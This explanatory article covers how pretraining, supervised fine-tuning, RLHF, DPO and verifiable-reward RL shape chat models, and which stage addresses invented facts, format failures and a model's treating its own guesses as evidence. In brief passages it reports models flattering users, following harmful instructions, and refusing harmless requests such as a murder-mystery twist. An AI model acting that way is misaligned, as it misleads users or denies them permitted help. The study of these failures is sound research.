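# Self-supervised pretraining and human-feedback fine-tuning: which training stage addresses which chat model failure

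## What does each training stage teach a chat model to do?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model trained to answer people in conversation. Its neural network takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write a reply, the software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws the token that marks the end of the reply.

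Developers first train the network to predict existing text. This stage, self-supervised pretraining, is by far the longest and produces a base model. Fine-tuning then turns the base model into a chat model, using written examples of good replies, comparisons between replies, and problems whose answers a program can check. The chat model still invents facts, sounds more confident than its accuracy warrants, flatters the user, ignores parts of an instruction, and builds on its own earlier mistakes. To find which stage causes a failure, or which could repair it, we first need to know what each stage trains the network to do.

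### Predicting text that someone else wrote

Pretraining has one objective. Given a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the training program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

At each position, the network receives the real text so far and assigns a probability p to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and about 4.6 when p is 1 in 100. The program adds up these losses over the whole text. This training is called "self-supervised" because the correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

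The context in this formula is always text that someone else wrote. If the network puts nearly all its probability on a wrong word at position ten, its loss increases, but the context for position eleven still contains the original word. When a deployed chat model generates text, each token it samples becomes part of the context for the next, including any mistakes.

The formula has no term for truth either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A developer would want the model to represent the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Training the model to predict what people write pushes it towards something like that.

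Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. The training examples are prompts followed by good replies, and developers usually compute the loss only on the reply tokens. This shifts the network's predictions from what tends to follow on the internet towards what a helpful assistant would write. The network still learns by imitation, and the context it sees in training is still written by people or another model rather than by the network itself.

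### Learning from comparisons

Writing a good reply is slow work, and people often find it easier to say which of two replies is better. Preference optimisation uses such comparisons. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two replies to a prompt after SFT and a human rater picks one. To turn the choices into numbers, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every reply y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that

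P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model modified to output a single number, to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

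The reward model then stands in for the raters. The chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the expected reward over replies that the model itself samples. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the model's probabilities p have drifted from those of a reference model p₀, normally the SFT model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text close to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the replies can collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

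RLHF is awkward to run, because it needs a second network and a constant supply of fresh samples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both. The RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper, and rearranging that solution expresses the reward of a reply as β times the logarithm of p/p₀, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two replies to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the separate reward model disappears with it. What remains is a loss on the preferred reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻:

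L = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out that weighting, the model could degenerate.

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but they train on different text. RLHF uses on-policy data, which is text sampled from the model during training. DPO uses stored pairs of replies. Ideally these come from the SFT model, and they match the model's own output less closely as training changes it. In practice, developers often reuse public collections of pairs whose replies came from another model. Such data is off-policy from the start, as is all the data in pretraining and SFT.

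### Checked answers

A newer stage, reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, replaces judgements of quality with automatic checks. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming task, and a program compares the answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system in full. The Olmo 3 family of models comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that released the training data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models.

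For each prompt, the Olmo 3 system samples a group of replies, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average. If two of eight replies to a maths problem are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training makes replies with a positive number more likely and the others less likely. If all the replies in a group are right, or all are wrong, they provide no training signal, so the system discards the group. Every token of a reply receives the same credit, so the score doesn't identify the step where a solution went wrong. The replies are nearly on-policy because they come from copies of the model that can lag only slightly behind the one in training, and the objective corrects for the lag. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, and report that this did not destabilise training.

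Two differences between the stages matter most for explaining failures. One is whether the model itself wrote the tokens in its context, because training can penalise what a model does after its own mistake only if such mistakes occur in training. The other is what the grader knows, because a rater who cannot tell a true date from a false one cannot teach the model the difference.

| Stage | Who wrote the context | What judges the output |
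|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Authors of existing text | The author's next token, true or false |
| SFT | Whoever wrote the example reply, a person or another model | The next token of the example |
| RLHF | The model in training | A reward model fitted to choices by raters, who bring only what they know or look up |
| DPO | Whichever model wrote the stored pairs | A stored label from a person, a judge model or a rule |
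| RL with verifiable rewards | The model in training | A program with an answer key or tests, which checks nothing else |

### From GPT-3 to Olmo 3

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, was a base model. Its users had to write a text whose likely continuation would be what they wanted, such as a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. The first ChatGPT, in November 2022, added SFT and RLHF. OpenAI had already tried this method on GPT-3, producing InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) stresses that InstructGPT and GPT-3 share an architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data, which made InstructGPT better at following explicit constraints. The division between self-supervised pretraining and human feedback is accurate for these historical models.

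It fits Olmo 3 less well, starting with the base model. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages and 14% from academic PDFs, with code and mathematics making up most of the rest. A midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens follows, with about 57.5 billion from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. These include about 6 billion tokens of instructions with answers and 8 billion of worked-out reasoning. A last stage trains on long documents. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore been trained on a good deal of question-and-answer text before fine-tuning, and the team included it deliberately. In a trial without the instruction and reasoning data, the base model's average score was 48.8 instead of 50.7.

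Fine-tuning then splits into three branches. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and the experimental RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

- SFT uses about 2.15 million prompts. Models wrote many of the replies, and where an older collection contained answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the team replaced them with answers from OpenAI's later GPT-4.1.
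- DPO uses about 260,000 prompts. For many pairs the preferred reply comes from Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, and the rejected one from its tiny sibling Qwen3 0.6B. No one compares the two texts; the label follows from the size of the model. For other pairs a GPT model acts as judge.
- Reinforcement learning uses about 172,000 prompts. Programs grade the mathematics, the code and the instructions with checkable constraints (a word limit, say), while Qwen3 32B grades open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1.

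People still contribute to Olmo 3's training, but they mostly no longer grade the model's responses, so "human feedback" describes the second half of training only loosely. Real users typed many of the prompts, domain experts wrote the reference answers to one set of college-level exam questions, and the developers used informal "vibe tests" to help choose between candidate models. Human preferences presumably also influence training indirectly through the judge models, which their makers probably tuned on human ratings. It is hard to say how far the leading commercial models have also moved away from human grading, since their developers publish much less about their data.

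### Tracing a failure to a stage

Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. A researcher can ask successive checkpoints the same questions to see at which stage a behaviour appears, grows or fades. The scores that Ettinger and colleagues report on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, show how this comparison works and how easily it could mislead.

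| PopQA score | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Think 32B (3.0) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Instruct 32B (3.1) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

In all four lines the score rises with DPO and falls with reinforcement learning. Random variation in sampling probably doesn't explain this, because repeated runs of the test typically differ by less than 0.2 points. Differences in reply length could explain it. The developers list the test's answer extraction as exact-match recall, which usually means that a reply scores if the reference answer occurs anywhere in it, so a long reply that mentions several candidates has more chances. Preference training tends to lengthen replies, which the team tried to curb in the Instruct data. Without a comparison at equal length, the table cannot show whether DPO adds factual knowledge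 or reinforcement learning removes it.

Prompt format can do much worse damage. In one midtraining trial, the team used chat data containing the special marker tokens of a chat template, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model could still do arithmetic, but it was putting marker tokens in its answers, and the score fell mostly because the program that extracts the result couldn't handle them. A base model that gets its questions in an unfamiliar chat format, or a chat model that gets them without its usual one, may also fail because of the format rather than a lack of ability.

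Base and chat models are also often evaluated on different test suites. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 40.0, and the Instruct model of the same size scores 65.1 after SFT. This 25-point gap does not measure how much SFT contributed, because the two suites use different settings and the chat suite allows up to 32,768 tokens of output.

The name of a stage also doesn't identify what changed in it. Moving from SFT to DPO changes both the objective and the data. Ettinger and colleagues separated the two in an experiment on a 7B Think model that had an average score of 70.3 after SFT. Training it further to imitate the preferred replies in the DPO set lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same replies, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9. In this experiment, the gain came from the contrast within each pair rather than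 the quality of the preferred replies. The order of the stages also complicates comparisons. Instruct SFT starts from the Think model after its own SFT, so a comparison between the base model and Instruct SFT covers two rounds of fine-tuning. In a test at the 7B size, this starting point raised the average score by 3.3 points.

Much writing on the subject attributes failures to training stages without testing checkpoints from those stages. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) apply coding rules to 30 selected papers to sort the causes of invented facts into data, training and inference, and they acknowledge that this involves judgement. A survey like this can identify possible causes, but confirming them requires testing the checkpoints.

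Several research groups now compare checkpoints from more than one family of models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses chains of checkpoints from OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open recipe from the same institute, and records the exact snapshot of each file. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, is especially convenient for studying pretraining because its developers released thousands of intermediate checkpoints (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). *Represented but misread* (2026) adds Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, while OLMo 2's developers ran it afterwards. If a change appears after DPO in both families, DPO's place in the sequence is less likely to explain it. The same study includes RL-Zero, which shows what reinforcement learning does to a base model without SFT first.

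Released checkpoints still provide only observational evidence. Their developers chose them partly for good benchmark scores, and the released Think SFT model is a weighted merge of two training runs. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) instead runs a controlled experiment with the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It repeats midtraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for a treated model and a control, with identical post-training settings, so any final difference can be attributed to the treatment much more confidently. But training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including about 47 days for the base model, and few groups have the compute to do that twice to find the source of one failure.

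## Which failures of a base model does fine-tuning fix most readily?

A little fine-tuning nearly eliminates some failures in the form of a conversation. Given a question, a base model may add more questions instead of answering, or write both sides of the exchange and never stop. These failures are easy to trace without a second training run because they are obvious in the base model and rare after fine-tuning.

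*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes several examples from the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. One prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 produced three more story requests. Another asked what a list in a piece of code was for, and GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options without choosing one. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 wrote and answered two new questions. OpenAI's researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, but GPT-3 did answer the code question about half of the time.

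These continuations are good predictions of web text, but a chat user wants a reply. Story requests often appear on the web in lists of writing exercises, and questions about code appear in exams. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with the theories of gravity and relativity because it was predicting how a random webpage would continue. A base model also fails to stop after answering because it learns where documents end, and few web pages end after a single answer. It can respond to an insult with abuse for a similar reason, since the text that follows an insult on a forum is often another insult.

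One way to write this down is to sort documents into kinds k, such as exam papers, help forums and interviews:

p(reply | prompt) = Σₖ p(k | prompt) · p(reply | prompt, k)

The first factor is the probability that the prompt comes from a document of kind k, and the second describes how such a document would continue. If the code question looks equally like an exam and a help forum, about half of the sampled replies will be answer options. Even if the network contains no list of document kinds, the formula separates two defects. The model may give most of the weight to the wrong kind of document, or it may continue even the right kind badly. The first defect should take much less training to correct.

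### InstructGPT

OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in the three steps of classic RLHF, with about 40 contractors supplying the human data. The SFT set covered about 13,000 prompts. To train the six-billion-parameter reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. For the largest model, SFT took about 0.13% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning took about 1.6%. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT models had become the default for paying customers.

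The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prefix with examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for that prefix. The preference for InstructGPT also held among raters who had produced none of the training data, and on prompts that customers had originally written for GPT-3.

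InstructGPT still had trouble with instructions that contain several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also accepted false premises. When asked a question about eating socks, it listed theories on why people might need to eat them.

On closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where a reply should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that range from harmless to offensive, but only when the models were instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the models were instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Fine-tuning had mainly made the model better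 at following instructions.

### What SFT achieved and what RLHF added

The researchers also tested the intermediate models. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter versions. InstructGPT is the model for which the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, respectful prompt (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
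| Toxicity, offensive prompt (lower is better) | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

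SFT alone accounts for nearly all of the drop in toxicity under a respectful prompt, and it seems to account for the drop in made-up content too. OpenAI reported rates of made-up content of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT (the paper gives 21% for InstructGPT). Raters still preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model about 73% of the time.

Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, suggest one reason for that preference. SFT raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52% but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. Nearly half of the SFT model's true answers gave the user little information. After RLHF, almost every true answer was also informative. A model that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong, which may also help explain the low rate of made-up content after SFT.

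OpenAI called the losses on the last three tests an "alignment tax". SFT caused some of the damage, and RLHF without pretraining text caused more on all three. Mixing in the pretraining text repaired much of it, but raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual value did not in a trial with the smallest model. Some of the remaining loss probably came from the form of the answers. When the prompt included a few solved examples, InstructGPT scored 69.9 on SQuADv2 against GPT-3's 69.8, and 33.3 on DROP against 35.3.

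Some of the difference between the columns may come from supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The SFT model in the table was trained for 16 passes over its demonstrations, while the RLHF runs started from a separate SFT model trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

The choice of examples mattered as well as the method. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections are mostly tasks that a program can easily score, such as classification, whereas most customers wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

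### The superficial alignment hypothesis

OpenAI described fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts alone rarely brought out. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generalized a similar idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. Under this hypothesis, fine-tuning would change the weights p(k | prompt) in the formula above and leave the continuations unchanged.

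To test the claim, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on only 1,000 examples, without any preference data. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human raters compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chat models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's reply equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. They judged LIMA's reply equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases.

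In trials with a smaller LLaMA, using 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the replies, but filtering the examples for quality raised the replies' rating by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's training set initially contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the team added 30 dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46. To make the model stop at the end of its turn, the team added a new token instead of using the existing end-of-text token, which might carry other meanings from pretraining.

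LIMA also got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text as its replies improved. OpenAI's team had seen a similar pattern in its SFT models, which got worse at predicting held-out demonstrations after the first pass through the data, even though raters preferred the later versions. These results suggest that prediction loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues instead chose LIMA's checkpoint by hand.

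Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did no fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, places a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in total. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of Meta's chat version. With two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official chat models, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 for the largest Llama 2. The style of the sample replies mattered a great deal, since plainly written ones raised the small Llama 2 only to 3.18.

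The same team looked for the places where fine-tuning changes a model's predictions. They generated replies with the Llama 2 chat model and checked how the base model ranked each token. On average, the base model ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The differences clustered near the start of the reply and in words such as "However" and "sorry", while the words that stated facts mostly stayed the same.

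This measurement favours the hypothesis more than it should, because the chat model wrote the context at every position. Lin and colleagues note that a base model can fluently answer a question once the reply begins "Thank you for asking! The", but may never write those words on its own. In a 200-token reply, the remaining 7.8% is also about 16 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token, and any one of them could change the rest of the text.

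Newer base models make such tests harder to interpret. If an Olmo 3 base model behaved well after three sample exchanges, it could have learned this from the instruction data in its midtraining as much as from ordinary web pages.

### Objections from mathematics and reasoning

LIMA and URIAL did well on tests where presentation counts heavily. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that coding, mathematics and interactive agent tasks may still require fine-tuning. Most objections to the hypothesis are based on tasks like these.

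*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares two copies of a base model, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself, either school arithmetic or questions that need several steps of reasoning. The copy trained on task examples did far better. If a model only had to learn how an assistant answers, LIMA's examples should have worked about as well.

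*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to separate the shallow part of what alignment teaches a chat model, roughly the choice of wording, from the rest. Its method adds only this shallow part to a base model. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this alone lowered the score on a toxicity test by 0.77, to zero. Accuracy on school arithmetic rose by 10.3 percentage points, but only to 14.0%, and the truthfulness score improved to 0.66. Both remained below the fully fine-tuned model's results.

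*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work which found that formatting and style stop improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. In the paper's own experiments on the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a minimal amount of SFT that taught only the structure of an answer was enough to start reinforcement learning, which then improved the reasoning. The researchers expect the same of larger models but have not tested it.

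Part of the dispute is over what "already having the capability" means. Showing that a model needs many examples to reach its best score in mathematics refutes the hypothesis only if the phrase means that a few examples should be enough. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a definition that avoids this ambiguity, based on how long a program one needs, given the model, to perform a task well. Experiments with Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3, another open model, found that strong performance was already achievable after pretraining, and that post-training made the necessary programs dramatically shorter. On this account, the hypothesis is largely right that capabilities come from pretraining, but it is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a usable product needs, because users won't write the long programs themselves.

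### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user of the chat model is talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates. The three researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and they support the idea with a survey of evidence from models' behaviour, the way training generalises and studies of models' internal workings.

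In the formula, k would now stand for the kind of person speaking, which would explain why small training sets have such broad effects. Thirty dialogues can't cover every situation in which a model might lose track of a conversation, but they are strong evidence about the kind of speaker who produced them. Pretraining has already taught the model how such speakers behave in other situations. OpenAI's contractors wrote almost entirely in English, yet InstructGPT also followed instructions in French, although it sometimes answered in English.

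If the available characters come from human writing, the account also predicts a human-like style. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post on the same idea, says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. But post-training both selects and refines a character in this account, and "refines" could cover almost any change that training might make. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour *the persona selection model* covers, and whether some source of agency might exist outside the Assistant character.

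### Refusal

Refusing harmful requests is part of the Assistant's role, but making a model answer questions does not automatically make it refuse them. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm. OpenAI had told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data, and left refusals for later work.

A few examples can also make a model much safer. LIMA's training set contained 13 harmful or hostile prompts with replies that partly or fully declined, and the model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to only 6 of the 10 prompts with a malicious purpose, and was more likely to fail when the user didn't state that purpose openly. For the small Llama 2 base model, URIAL raised the safety score from 1.57 to 4.29 with three sample exchanges and to 4.97 with eight, although the eight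 examples slightly lowered every other score.

Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Lin and colleagues found that the largest Llama 2 chat model declined to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the base model with URIAL kept a better balance. A high refusal rate on a test also doesn't show that the behaviour is robust. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that refusal training can be shallow, and later work has looked for ways to deepen it.

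## How does a model come to take its own words as evidence?

A chat model can reply in the right form and still mishandle a question it can't answer. When a user asks who wrote an obscure paper, the model may guess a name and then add that person's university and earlier work as though the name were settled. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that guesses "Maxwell" and then becomes more committed to that answer. The auto-suggestive error is a second mistake, separate from the wrong guess, in which the model assigns Maxwell a higher probability because the word "Maxwell" is now in its context.

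*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) traces the error to the model treating words it chose itself as if a human writer had chosen them. People who write about a paper usually know who wrote it, so a name in pretraining text is good evidence about the author. A name that the model drew at random looks the same in the context, but it is not evidence about who wrote the paper. On this account, the error can arise even if the training data contains no false statements and the network predicts human text without flaws.

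### Conditioning and intervening

The argument depends on the distinction in causal inference between observing something and causing it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a farmer's sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and water from either makes the pavement slippery. If the farmer finds that the sprinkler has been running for a long time, he learns something about the season, and therefore about the rain. He would learn nothing about the season by switching the sprinkler on himself, even though it would put the same water on the pavement.

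Someone who finds the sprinkler on should condition on that observation, using P(slippery | d), where d is how long the sprinkler runs. Switching the sprinkler on is an intervention, written P(slippery | do(d)). One calculates the effect of an intervention by removing the link from the season to the sprinkler and keeping every other link.

The season is a confounder here because it affects both the sprinkler's running time and the rain. If nobody recorded the season, it would be a latent confounder. For a language model, a latent confounder is anything the writer knew that the preceding words don't reveal, such as who really wrote the paper, what the writer saw that morning or what they were trying to achieve.

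### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the error with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of many games, but the records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize, and an expert opens one of them. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens either box, the model predicts a prize in it with probability 1. This prediction is correct, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

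Now the model plays in the expert's place. It draws a box from its own predictions, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

and the model predicts a prize with certainty. Had the coin landed the other way, it would have been equally certain about box 2. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, its probability for the location of the prize stays where it was:

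P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = ½

P(prize | do(a=1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

Once the box is open, the two ways of updating on its contents are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

They differ only by the factor P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew θ would have chosen a. The calculation should include this factor only when the expert, rather than the model, chose a.

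The choice a still appears in the last factor of both formulas, so a model that treats its choice as an intervention takes into account which box it opened. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives no answer here, because the expert never finds a frog and so every term in the formula is zero. A real network would still produce some prediction, but nothing in its training would have determined which.

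Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, describe a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses it to simulate more. She wouldn't add the simulated data to the real data and refit the model, because they only reflect what the model already assumed. Then she learns that the source of the real data will receive her simulated data and respond to them. She now needs the simulated data to interpret the response, but she still shouldn't treat them as evidence about the source. A chat model is in the same position whenever a user replies to something it wrote.

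How a model should treat its own words also depends on what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the box were chosen first and the prize placed to match, opening box 1 would settle where the prize is. Fiction works the same way: when a model names a character Maxwell, that becomes the character's name, and the rest of the story should use it. A model that always disregarded its own words could not keep a story consistent. It has to distinguish words that make something true from words that only report it.

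### From boxes to chat

An invented example shows how large the effect could be in a conversation. Suppose a paper has four possible authors and the model gives each a probability of 25%. People who write about such papers name the right author 95% of the time, and their mistakes are split evenly among the other three. A user asks who wrote the paper, and the model draws one of the four names.

Before the model samples a name, its probability for that author is 25%. Conditioning on the name multiplies the prior of 0.25 by 0.95 for the named author and by 0.05/3 for each of the other three, which gives the named author 95% after normalizing. Intervening leaves the probability at 25%, which is how often the guess is right. If the next sentence is about the author's career, a model that conditions will nearly always write about the career of the person it happened to name.

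Suppose the user objects, and that people object six times as often to a wrong name as to a right one. A model that conditioned on its guess lowers its probability that the name is right from 95% to 76%, so it will still mostly defend the guess. A model that intervened lowers it from 25% to about 5%.

In this example, the model's unjustified confidence equals the human writers' reliability. If they named the right author only 70% of the time, conditioning on its own guess would lead the model to assign that guess a 70% probability. Selecting accurate pretraining text would therefore make this error worse, even if it also taught the model more facts.

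Ortega and colleagues write the rule for language models in terms of four words. People supply x₁ and x₃, the model generates x₂, and the task is to predict x₄. The correct probabilities for the hidden information are

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The user's third word counts as evidence, and its meaning may depend on what the model wrote before it. The missing factor is P(x₂ | θ, x₁), which ordinary next-token prediction would include. A network that has learned to predict human text well will predict as though it had included that factor for every word in the context, even though it doesn't calculate the factors one by one and nobody could list everything that θ might contain.

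The paper's example of the error in conversation is less convincing. In an imagined exchange, a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it to tacos and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it returns to cheeseburgers. Both the customer and the assistant had most recently said tacos, so a model that treated everything in its context as evidence should have stayed with tacos. The exchange looks more like a failure to use the correction than a model taking its own words as evidence.

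In a related experiment, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, let GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue a human text for 32 tokens and then switched back to the original. They measured how much this raised the loss on the first human token after the switch, averaged over 20,000 positions. The loss rose by 8.7 when the model sampled the 32 tokens freely, by 9.6 when it always took the most probable token, and by 6.4 when the tokens were random instead.

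The model's own fluent text thus worsened its next prediction more than noise did. This would be expected if the model processes its own text as it does any other, but the experiment does not test that explanation. A fluent passage by another person might have worsened the prediction just as much. Tests of self-conditioning come closer to the failure in chat. In these tests, researchers put a model's own errors into its context and measure how many more it makes.

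### The five-armed bandit

A single guess cannot show whether later evidence would correct the error. To examine this, Ortega and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payout rates. The best of the five arms pays with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm but is careless, picking it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

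The learner has an accurate model of the expert and the machines, but it is not told which arm is best. In each round, it calculates the probability that the expert would pick each arm, given the rounds so far, and draws its own choice from those probabilities.

Suppose the learner pulls arm 3. Under conditioning, the choice itself multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1, which is 6. A loss then divides the odds by 0.75/0.25, which is 3. The odds have doubled overall, although the only real evidence was a failure. Under intervening, the choice counts for nothing and the loss cuts the odds to a third. Starting from five equally likely arms, one pull has these effects:

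| Probability that the pulled arm is the best | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the choice, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a win | 82% | 43% |
| After a loss | 33% | 8% |

An arm that loses four times in a row would reach 80% under conditioning.

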